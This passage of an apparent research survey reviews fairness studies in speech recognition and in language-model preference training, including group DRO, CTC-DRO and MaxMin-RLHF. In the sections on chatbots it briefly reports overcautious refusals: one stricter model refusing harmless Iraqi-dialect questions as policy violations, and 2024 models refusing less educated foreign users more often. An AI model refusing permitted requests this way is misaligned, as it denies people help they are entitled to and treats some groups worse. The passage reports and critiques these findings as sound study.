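On Tatar, the phoneme layer nearly halved the word error rate. On English, the phoneme layer and the projector were almost equal when the encoder had learned frequent groups of phonemes with word boundaries marked, but the projector was ahead when the encoder had learned single phonemes. The projector also did better with a phoneme-trained encoder than with one not trained on phonemes. However, only the phoneme-trained encoder had been fine-tuned on the English recordings, so some of the projector's gain may come from extra training on the same kind of speech and not from phonemes.

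Li and colleagues froze the same encoder in both Tatar systems, so the difference comes from how the encoder was connected to the language model. But the encoder had already learned phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar. The phoneme system could use that training directly, while the projector had to learn from 20 hours of data how to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model could use.

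A later experiment without this advantage gave the opposite result on Tatar. In *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026) used an encoder that was pretrained on unlabeled speech and had to learn each language's phonemes from the training recordings. They compared a phoneme layer with a direct connection through a projector, and also tested the direct connection with a language model first trained to turn phonemes into text. The table gives word error rates for Tatar and Urdu and character error rates for Japanese and Chinese.

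| Language and hours of speech | Phoneme layer | Direct connection | Direct, language model trained on phonemes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatar, 8.3 | 55.8% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Urdu, 8.4 | 28.8% | 29.3% | 28.4% |
| Japanese, 10 | 18.1% | 20.8% | 11.7% |
| Japanese, 36 | 14.8% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Chinese, 10 | 11.4% | 39.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese, 50 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| Chinese, full set | 7.0% | 6.5% | 4.1% |

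In Japanese and Chinese, the phoneme layer helped when speech was scarce and hurt when there was more. The earlier least-squares illustration showed the same pattern for a slightly incomplete layer. Tatar does not fit this pattern, probably because 8.3 hours of speech were too few to learn the layer itself.

The system in the last column does at least as well as the phoneme layer in every row, although nothing in it forces the information through phonemes. Its encoder and language model were both trained on phonemes before being joined. Without the encoder's phoneme training, the direct connection's error was close to 100%. The language model's phoneme training may have helped partly because it included a large amount of text in the target language. Magoshi and colleagues did not run a control that trained the language model on the same text without phonemes.

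### No test on the worst-served speakers of one language

Tatar is a whole language, but speech recognizers often perform worst for people who speak a well-covered language with a less common accent or dialect. No published experiment appears to compare a phoneme layer with a direct connection for each accent or dialect within one language.

The Tatar result may not carry over. In the audit by Saha and colleagues, phoneme recognizers themselves had higher measured error for some non-native speakers. Mojarad and Tang also cite an analysis of Dutch and Mandarin recognizers in which pronunciation differences explained only a fraction of the gaps between speaker groups, so better phonemes could close only that fraction.

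The nearest experiment on accents is in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (Dahal, Guragain and colleagues, 2026). It added six small modules to a speech recognizer, one for each broad class of sound, such as vowels or nasals. A phoneme recognizer helps decide which two modules process each slice of audio. The modules have fixed meanings, but they are not a structured layer because the sound itself still passes through.

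They trained on English speech from speakers of five first languages and tested on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. Compared with a single module for all sounds, the phonetic modules lowered error for every accent:

| Accent left out of training | Single module | Six phonetic modules | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (highest error) | 19.97% | 18.14% | 9% |
| Mandarin | 13.05% | 11.76% | 10% |
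| Arabic | 10.87% | 9.56% | 12% |
| Spanish | 10.41% | 9.21% | 12% |
| Hindi | 7.34% | 6.01% | 18% |
| Korean (lowest error) | 6.66% | 5.21% | 22% |

The Vietnamese speakers improved the most in absolute points but the least relative to their baseline. No other group did worse, but each accent had only four speakers. Dahal and colleagues also didn't test six modules without phonetic roles, so the gain could come from having more modules. The phoneme recognizer assigned only 36% of the accented audio slices to the correct class out of six. To compensate, they let the system blend its phoneme labels with a learned choice of modules.

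Two other studies tested learned units of speech that have no names. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) examined models that identify which language someone is speaking. Adding the sequence of recognized speech sounds to a standard model helped on accented speech more than adding a sequence of unnamed units did, while results on standard speech stayed about the same. That is some evidence for named units, though identifying a language is much easier than transcribing it. *Advanced Modeling of Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit with L1-L2 Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used only unnamed units, learned from both English and Japanese speech. These units substantially improved recognition of Japanese-accented English when little accented speech was available for training. Units may not need names to help with an accent if they are learned partly from the speakers' first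 language.

### Compression without fixed meanings

Systems that connect an encoder to a language model usually shorten the sequence of audio vectors first, because the encoder produces many per second. This compresses the information in one layer, unlike pruning, and does not assign meanings to the vectors.

Shortening the audio could hurt some speakers more than others. Compression doesn't target accent, but it may discard the small phonetic differences that a recognizer needs to follow an unfamiliar accent. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report that accent and words are entangled, as they were in the accent-deletion experiments.

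Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognizers on about 43,000 English recordings. Their measure of fairness is the worst-to-best ratio, which is the highest word error rate among the groups divided by the lowest. Accent labels came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Ethnicity labels came from Fair-Speech, in which everyone read the same prompts. Three of the recognizers have language models of roughly similar size but compress the audio to different degrees:

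| Model | Compression | Best and worst accent | Accent ratio | Best and worst ethnic group | Ethnicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 4.4%, 8.0% | 1.82 | 2.8%, 8.5% | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 4.0%, 8.0% | 2.00 | 3.4%, 11.7% | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 3.1%, 10.4% | 3.30 | 5.3%, 13.4% | 2.53 |

The accent ratio rises with compression. The ethnicity ratio rises and then falls, and is lowest for the model that compresses most. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that compression destroys the fine detail that accents depend on, while a recognizer can still recover the patterns that matter for ethnicity. They did not test that explanation, and the error rates suggest a simpler one.

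Granite has the lowest ethnicity ratio because it had higher error than Qwen3 on all seven ethnic groups, and the increase was proportionally larger for the best-served groups. Error for white speakers was 10.0% with Granite and 2.8% with Qwen3. Much of the accent result also comes from the best-served group. Granite did better than Qwen3 on Canadian speakers, and if its lowest error had matched Qwen3's 4.4%, its accent ratio would have been about 2.4. Granite still did worse than Qwen3 on the accents it served worst, with 10.4% error on Indian-accented speech against 7.8%.

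### When a better model has a worse ratio

Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognizers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors on their speech (8.5%), but its ethnicity ratio is higher than that of three models that served them worse:

| Model | Error for Black speakers | Lowest error of any group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 5.3% | 2.28 |
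| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 5.3% | 2.53 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 |

As in the pruning study, a ratio can rise while every group improves, because it divides by the best group's error. If Granite-Speech-2B improved by four points for both its best and worst groups, their error rates would be 1.3% and 9.4%, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 7.2. Ginjala and colleagues call Qwen3's relative gap the highest, but five other models in their results have higher ones. They recommend Granite-Speech-8B where ethnic fairness matters most. That is hard to justify because Qwen3 had lower error for every ethnic group, so preferring Granite on these figures would be leveling down.

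### Why three models cannot isolate compression

Each level of compression has only one model of similar size, and the three models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. By chance alone, three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six. The ranking also depends on which version of each model is used. The smaller Qwen3 recognizer, with 0.6 billion parameters, has the same low compression as the larger one and an accent ratio of 2.72. Using it instead would make the three ratios 2.72, 2.00 and 3.30, and the trend would disappear. Granite's larger version compresses the audio exactly as its smaller one does, but its accent ratio is 3.74. A proper test would train one encoder and one language model on the same recordings and change only how much the audio is compressed.

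Whisper large-v3, an OpenAI model with a different design, has the highest accent ratio of the nine models (5.34), and compression doesn't explain it. It tends to insert words that nobody said when the speaker has an Indian accent. In one recording, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Such insertions made up about half of its errors on Indian-accented speech. Its error on that speech was 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for a Whisper model one-sixth its size.

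Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings in 12 ways. When they silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the ethnicity ratio fell for every model because error became very high for every group. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's accent ratio from 1.82 to 2.96, as error on Indian-accented speech rose from 7.8% to 11.3% and error on Canadian speech fell slightly. Equal error rates across groups on clean recordings are therefore weak evidence of equal error rates in a noisy room.

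The damaged recordings also provide the best evidence that compression matters. With 30% of the audio silenced, repeated phrases made up about 3% of the words that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B wrongly inserted, about 30% for Canary and 49% to 57% for the two Granite models. The order of the models again matches how much they compress the audio, but the same differences between the models could explain it.

### Why the usual speech loss misleads group DRO

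Worst-group training changes the objective but not the information that reaches the language model. Group DRO needs losses that are comparable across groups, but for many speech recognizers they aren't.

These recognizers train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which uses recordings and transcripts that don't mark when each letter occurs. For each short slice of audio, the model assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. The text comes from merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, the word "at" can appear over three slices in five ways: aat, att, a–t, –at and at–. The model's probability for "at" is the sum of the probabilities of these five sequences, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

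Longer recordings tend to have higher losses. Suppose a model gives "a", "t" and the blank a probability of one-third each in every slice. With three slices, the probability of "at" is 5/27, or 0.19, and the loss is 1.69. With six slices, 70 sequences spell "at", each with a probability of 1/729, so the probability of "at" is 0.096 and the loss is 2.34. The loss is 39% higher even though the word and the model's uncertainty about each slice are the same.

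In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) used languages as the groups. Group DRO gave Spanish extra weight because its recordings were often long and had high losses, even though Spanish was among the languages the models recognized best. Speakers and recording conditions also make some loss unavoidable, and the amount varies by language. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem.

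### Two repairs

CTC-DRO changes how the losses are measured and how the weights respond to them.

The first change is to compare languages over about the same duration of speech, whether their recordings are long or short. Each training batch contains roughly 50 seconds of recordings from one language, and the algorithm adds up the losses in the batch. It updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

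The second change slows the growth of weights that are already large. Where group DRO multiplies a group's weight q by exp(η × loss), with step size η, CTC-DRO multiplies it by

exp(η × loss / (q + α))

where α is a positive constant. A group with a large q gets a smaller push for the same loss. In the example below, three languages start with unequal weights, α is 0.5, and η is 0.5, far larger than the values of 0.001 or less that the researchers used.

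| Language | Loss | Old weight | After group DRO | After CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.587 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.286 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.127 |

For language A, the CTC-DRO multiplier is exp(0.5 × 3.0 / 1.2) = 3.49, and for B it is exp(0.5 × 2.5 / 0.7) = 5.96. B's weight grows relative to A's because it starts much smaller, even though B's loss is lower. If the losses never changed, group DRO would eventually put all the weight on A, while CTC-DRO would settle where loss / (q + α) is equal for every language, which here gives A half the weight, B a third and C a sixth. The language with the highest loss still gets the most weight, but the others keep enough for the model to keep learning them. The larger α is, the more the update behaves like ordinary group DRO.

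### What the repairs achieved

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, MMS and XLS-R, on sets of six languages. In most experiments, each language had one hour of training speech. They compared CTC-DRO with group DRO and with average-error training, which also used the length-matched batches. CTC-DRO had the lowest error for the worst language in all 14 combinations of encoder, language set and amount of data. The largest reduction was 47.1%, for Cantonese, where character error fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. CTC-DRO reduced the average error over languages by up to 32.9% and raised it in only one combination. Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 and the worst language's error in seven.

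The next table shows four of these combinations. Each cell lists results for average-error training, group DRO and CTC-DRO, in that order. The average counts each language equally, so the last column follows from the other two.

| Languages and encoder | Worst language | Average of all six | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set with Japanese, MMS | 90.0 / 62.2 / 57.5 | 26.0 / 29.2 / 24.3 | 13.2 / 22.6 / 17.7 |
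| Set with Japanese, XLS-R | 114.8 / 92.9 / 71.5 | 29.9 / 36.8 / 23.8 | 12.9 / 25.6 / 14.3 |
| Set with Cantonese, MMS | 49.4 / 55.5 / 44.4 | 15.8 / 20.7 / 15.0 | 9.1 / 13.7 / 9.1 |
| Set with Cantonese, XLS-R | 68.8 / 58.8 / 45.0 | 19.0 / 21.6 / 15.8 | 9.0 / 14.2 / 10.0 |

In these four cases, the whole fall in average error came from the worst language. For MMS on the set with Japanese, the overall average improved, but the other five languages got worse by 4.5 points on average. In four more of the 14 combinations, the average for the other languages was unchanged or got worse by up to one point. The combination with the 32.9% reduction is not among these eight, so other languages may have gained there. CTC-DRO is clearly better than group DRO on both measures, but some languages can get worse even when the average error falls.

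On the set with Japanese, removing either repair gave worse results. With MMS, the worst language's character error was 57.5% with the full method, 84.6% without length matching and 102.1% without the slower weight updates (character error can exceed 100%). In a larger test with 18 languages and equal amounts of data, the worst language's error fell by about 9%. Even the main result for Cantonese leaves about half the characters wrong.

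### Fine-tuning on accented English

Languages differ far more than accents do, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) trained small add-on modules for Whisper on conversations in 26 English accents. Before fine-tuning, the largest model had an average error of 58.3% and a gap of 114 points between its best and worst accents. Ordinary fine-tuning, which minimizes average error, cut these to 26.7% and 30.1 points.

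They then tried group DRO and a combined objective that sums the average loss, the worst group's loss, a penalty on overconfident outputs and the invariant risk minimization penalty. Each cell gives the average error over accents, then the gap in points.

| Whisper model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 26.7 / 30.1 | 33.3 / 37.6 | 24.1 / 30.8 |
| Medium | 31.8 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 48.3 | 28.2 / 35.3 |
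| Small | 32.9 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 41.9 | 30.3 / 45.1 |
| Base | 38.7 / 47.9 | 44.3 / 43.0 | 33.7 / 59.8 |
| Tiny | 48.9 / 54.1 | 51.4 / 56.9 | 41.0 / 57.8 |

Group DRO alone had a higher average error than ordinary fine-tuning for every Whisper size, although it did better on Meta's Seamless models. The combined objective lowered the average error for every Whisper size but widened the gap between accents for four of the five. Swain and colleagues report that it improved recognition of every accent on Whisper, which would mean that the best-served accents gained more. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on accented recordings, which removed about 32 points of error for the largest Whisper model. The combined objective removed another 2.6.

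If accented recordings matter that much, worst-group training may be more useful for finding them. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, Kim, Lu and colleagues at Google (2024) used group DRO to train an accent recognition model. Its average accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.4%, but the standard deviation between accents fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points. They then used accent recognition to pick out Indian-accented speech from a large pool of YouTube audio and fine-tuned a speech recognizer on it. Error on Indian accents was 13.7%, compared with 15.2% after fine-tuning on the same amount of randomly chosen speech, and error on US accents stayed about the same.

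Changing the architecture has also helped every accent at once. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave a recognizer five parallel modules and at first steered each of five accents toward its own module. Later in training and in use, the system chose modules without accent labels. Each module also had to predict the transcript partway through the network. With the largest model, error fell for all 14 test accents, including nine absent from the fine-tuning data. It fell from 24.2% to 17.9% for Singaporean, the worst-served accent, and from 3.9% to 3.2% for Scottish, the best-served. Plain parallel modules, with neither accent labels nor transcript predictions, produced more than half of the Singaporean gain, so extra capacity explains a good part of it.

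### Gains that do not carry over

Fine-tuning a speech recognizer can make it fairer on the kind of speech it was tuned on and worse on other kinds. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, fine-tuned a small Whisper model on Fair-Speech and tested it on that data and three other collections: audiobooks, accented conversations and clinical interviews. The table gives word error rates for women, then men.

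| Test data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on gender-balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | 7.1 / 15.2 | 5.2 / 8.4 | 5.7 / 10.1 |
| Audiobooks | 7.3 / 7.9 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 8.0 / 8.8 |
| Accented conversations | 29.1 / 31.3 | 39.1 / 40.8 | 26.3 / 29.1 |
| Clinical interviews | 20.1 / 21.1 | 43.6 / 42.2 | 16.6 / 17.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the gender gap on Fair-Speech from 8.2 to 3.2 points, the smallest gap of any method tested. On the clinical interviews, it doubled the error for both women and men. On the accented conversations, it narrowed the gap slightly but made both groups about ten points worse, another case of leveling down. Fine-tuning on balanced data left a larger gap on Fair-Speech but lowered error for both groups on the conversations and the interviews.

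ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that balancing the data carries over better to other speech collections, but the learning rates may explain this result instead. They chose the rate separately for each method, and the one for ordinary fine-tuning was 100 times the one for balanced data. A model trained at such a low rate stays close to the original, so it is less likely to get worse at other kinds of speech. The original training data was also nearly balanced already, with 9,639 recordings of men and 11,537 of women. Results from a third method, which pulls together the model's representations of the same sentence in a male and a female voice, support this explanation. They ran this method once at each learning rate. The high-rate version failed on the other collections much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and the low-rate version held up much as balancing did, although the two versions also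 differed in how strongly they applied the method.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee equal results even within one language. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recognizer trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some than on others.

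## Groups of people and value-relevant behavior in language models

A speech recognizer has the same task for every speaker, which is to transcribe what they say. A chatbot's task is less clear. It may have to tell people things they would rather not hear, decide whether two users should get the same treatment, refuse some requests and give advice. These are value-relevant behaviors, which people judge as right or wrong as well as accurate or inaccurate.

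A model can serve one group of users worst in two ways. Under uneven delivery, everyone should get the same thing, such as a correct answer, but one group gets it less often. The speech studies measured this kind of failure. Under disagreement, groups want different things from the same prompt, much as one pronunciation can mean "pin" to some speakers and "pen" to others. Better training could in principle fix uneven delivery without making answers worse for anyone. Disagreement leaves errors that no single answer can remove, so the condition of reducible error fails unless the model can answer different people differently.

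### One standard, delivered unevenly

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American English, about 300 in each. Models of every size tested in all four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions.

One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. It may treat "building" as one unit and break "buildin'" into three. Yang made nine smaller models read both versions one character at a time, which removes that difference. The accuracy gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, so much of the problem seems to come from what the models learned during training.

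The gap also affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on mainstream English. They also steered conversations toward mainstream English when the user wrote in African American English. The steering is easier to defend than the lower accuracy and may not be a harm in itself. In *DialectLLM* (2026), annotators judged that up to 90% of the features on a standard list of dialect traits, depending on the dialect, should not appear in a chatbot's replies.

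Refusals can also be uneven across dialects. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 systems on Modern Standard Arabic and spoken Iraqi Arabic. Each model scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi questions. Dialect is only part of the reason, since those questions also covered knowledge of Iraq and reading official letters, on which no system scored above 56. Clearer evidence of uneven treatment comes from one model, a version with stricter safety settings, which consistently refused harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words as policy violations but answered every question in standard Arabic.

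In older models, refusals depended on who the user seemed to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) paired test questions with short user biographies. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 1.83% for Llama 3 and 0.03% for GPT-4. These are models from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

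In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had one language model rephrase questions as a white or Black man or woman might ask them, and a second, seven-billion-parameter model answer them. Accuracy was 60% for the phrasing attributed to Black women and 70% to 75% for the others. But a language model's imitation of Black women may reflect stereotypes more than how Black women speak. A majority vote over several rephrasings made the answers more alike across groups, but this does not rule out leveling down, because answers can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

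Advice is harder to compare because it has no answer key. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each long answer into claims and checks which claims the other answers support. The method reports a bias if answers to men and answers to women agree less with each other than answers within each group do. With ten answers per group, it compares 100 pairs across groups with 90 pairs within them. All 190 pairs come from the same 20 answers, so they are not independent, and the statistical test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The method also can't show which group got the worse advice.

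### When groups should get different answers

Identical treatment is sometimes the wrong standard. The military draft in the United States has applied only to men, so a model that describes men and women as equally subject to it is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters. In their method, the model first labels a situation as calling for equal or different treatment, then answers.

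The experiments covered ten models and four benchmarks, each with 1,000 situations that call for treating groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them equally. The two-step method had the highest score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The score is the share of different-treatment situations in which the model favored the right group. A companion measure divides the number of these correct picks by the sum of the correct picks and the equal-treatment situations in which the model wrongly favored a group. A model that favored the right group in every different-treatment situation, but also favored a group in every equal-treatment situation, would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

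The label in the first step resembles a structured layer with one unit, although the model still has the question as input when it answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced wrong labels with correct ones, the final answers did not always improve, and some got worse. Some leaky concept models respond to corrections in the same way.

The benchmarks also mark one answer as correct on questions that people dispute. One question is whether there should be a deliberate effort to recruit more Black or more white Americans as college teachers, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action would score the same model differently, so this is as much an example of disagreement as of uneven delivery.

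### Why one reward model averages people together

The usual way to train a chatbot on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. The standard assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

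P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

In an invented example, 80% of annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.2.

| | Chance of preferring A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Minority | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Single reward model | 0.76 | 1.15 |

The single model learns the average probability, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and ranks A above B for everybody. This average is 0.14 from the majority's probability and 0.56 from the minority's. Each distance is the gap between the groups' probabilities, 0.7, multiplied by the other group's share of annotators.

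*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general lower bound on a group's loss from the shared reward model. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the annotators grows. A second theorem extends the bound to the chatbot trained on that reward. Both bounds contain constants that are hard to measure, so they show that a gap must exist but not how large it is.

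The theorems assume that the reward model has no information about whose preference it is predicting. A reward model that receives the annotator's group as an input could fit both groups, but the chatbot would still have to give one answer to users it can't distinguish, which is the shared-rule problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect with annotators simulated by GPT-4. They changed the ratio of two user groups in the training data and recorded how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column below weights each group by its share of the training annotators.

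| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The average is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, while minority accuracy falls from 70% to below what guessing would give.

### Raising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF has two parts. It begins by sorting the annotators into clusters. Each cluster has its own reward model, and the algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that best explains that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. It then trains one chatbot to make the lowest group reward as high as possible:

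maximize over chatbots: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward. Group DRO replaced this kind of abrupt switching between groups with weights that change gradually.

In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A chatbot trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews and ignored length. The MaxMin chatbot wrote short, positive reviews. One review could please both groups because each was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

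A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated user groups. Each cell gives the two groups' win rates against the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pair | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
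| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin had the highest win rate for both groups in every row, so there is no sign here that the majority did worse. However, the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about seven points. MaxMin's reward models also learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fair comparison. The worst group's win rate was 1 to 6 points higher with MaxMin than in that column.

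*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin does badly when the minority is small, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. The paper's alternative compresses every answer into a narrow layer of unnamed units, learned from everyone's data, and each group gets its own weights on those units.

They tested both methods on film reviews and on school math problems, again with simulated groups. On the math problems, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score. A chatbot trained on the true rewards reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math.

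| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not listed | not listed | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On math, the shared layer helped while the minority was scarce and hurt once the minority made up 15% of the data, the same pattern as in the least-squares illustration. These scores cover only the minority, so they don't show how the layer affected the majority.

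### Worst-group training without a reward model

A few months after MaxMin-RLHF, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to preference training more directly. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. Let h be the log of how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training started, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. The loss on one comparison is

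loss = log(1 + exp(−β × h))

With β = 1, an unchanged chatbot has h = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer is now twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, h is 1.39 and the loss is 0.22. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Group robust preference optimization minimizes the largest group average, using the same kind of weight updates as group DRO. Small groups come up less often in training, so each of their examples counts for more. The paper proves that the method converges for convex losses, which includes the case where only a model's last layer is trained.

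In simulations with two artificial groups, the method had little advantage over reweighting by group size when the groups differed only in size. It had a much lower worst-group loss when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some setups, a variant that uses a squared loss overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst group than ordinary training did.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer counted as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. The squared-loss variant lowered loss and raised accuracy for the country where the model did worst, by shifting weight to the two countries where it started out worst.

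However, every prompt named the country whose opinion the model should give. The same question about Nigeria and about Japan therefore gave the model two different inputs, and it could answer both correctly. The experiment shows that worst-group training can even out how well a model predicts different countries' opinions, but it didn't test what happens when users who disagree send the same prompt. The test sets were also small, about a tenth of the data, which left roughly 31 questions for China.

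Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that maximizing worst-group performance may be too conservative. They propose a parameter that trades off worst-group against average performance, but leave choosing its value to future work.

### Letting the answer depend on the user

Many chatbots now have some information about their users from settings, custom instructions or saved memory. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use such information to serve several groups at once. If half the users value only answer A and half value only answer B, any fixed mixture of the two gives users, on average, half the value they could get. A chatbot with information about each user's type gives everyone the answer they value.

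People can belong to several groups at once, but each user gets one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of K groups could require 2ᴷ models. The new algorithm keeps one probability distribution over answers for each group, blends those of the groups a user belongs to, and learns from one comparison per user. With enough data, the result is on average at most slightly worse within each group than the best fixed distribution for that group. If a group is half as large, the algorithm needs about twice as many users in total to reach the same accuracy for it.

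Comparisons tell the algorithm which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. The paper measures the loss by distortion, the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed distribution divided by what it actually gets. As the data grows, the guarantee approaches

distortion ≤ (β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

β measures how consistently people pick the answer that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. It worsens as choices become more consistent because someone who slightly prefers A and someone who badly needs A then make the same choice. No algorithm can guarantee lower distortion if group membership is unrelated to preferences, but when nearly all members of a group share a favorite, distortion can approach 1.

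In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups. That group got about 93% of its best fixed benefit instead of 78%, and every group tested improved. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if others drink something different. With honesty, people may object to a chatbot that tells each group what it prefers to hear. Adapting to users can also disadvantage some of them, as the older models did when they refused less educated foreign users more often.

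Without group labels, a system has to infer who wants what. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, clustered 60 simulated raters by the answers they preferred and trained a reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Accuracy improved for every group. However, the initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from chance, so some of the gain may come from replacing a reward model that had learned almost nothing.

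### Who counts as a group

All these methods need defined groups before they can protect the worst-off one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), researchers usually form these groups from demographics or from patterns in the preferences themselves. The choice of grouping can change which chatbot is best.

Suppose that 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and that the mix is the same among younger and older users. If the groups are the two age groups, always giving short answers maximizes worst-group satisfaction, because it satisfies 60% of each group, but the people who want long answers never get one. If the groups are instead the two preferences, the optimum for the same users is to give short answers half the time, which satisfies 50% of each group and lowers average satisfaction from 60% to 50%.

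A max-min objective treats a group with 1% of the annotators the same as one with 99%. It therefore protects a small religious community just as much as a small cluster of people who want a chatbot to confirm false medical claims. Someone has to decide which preferences deserve protection, because the algorithm can't.

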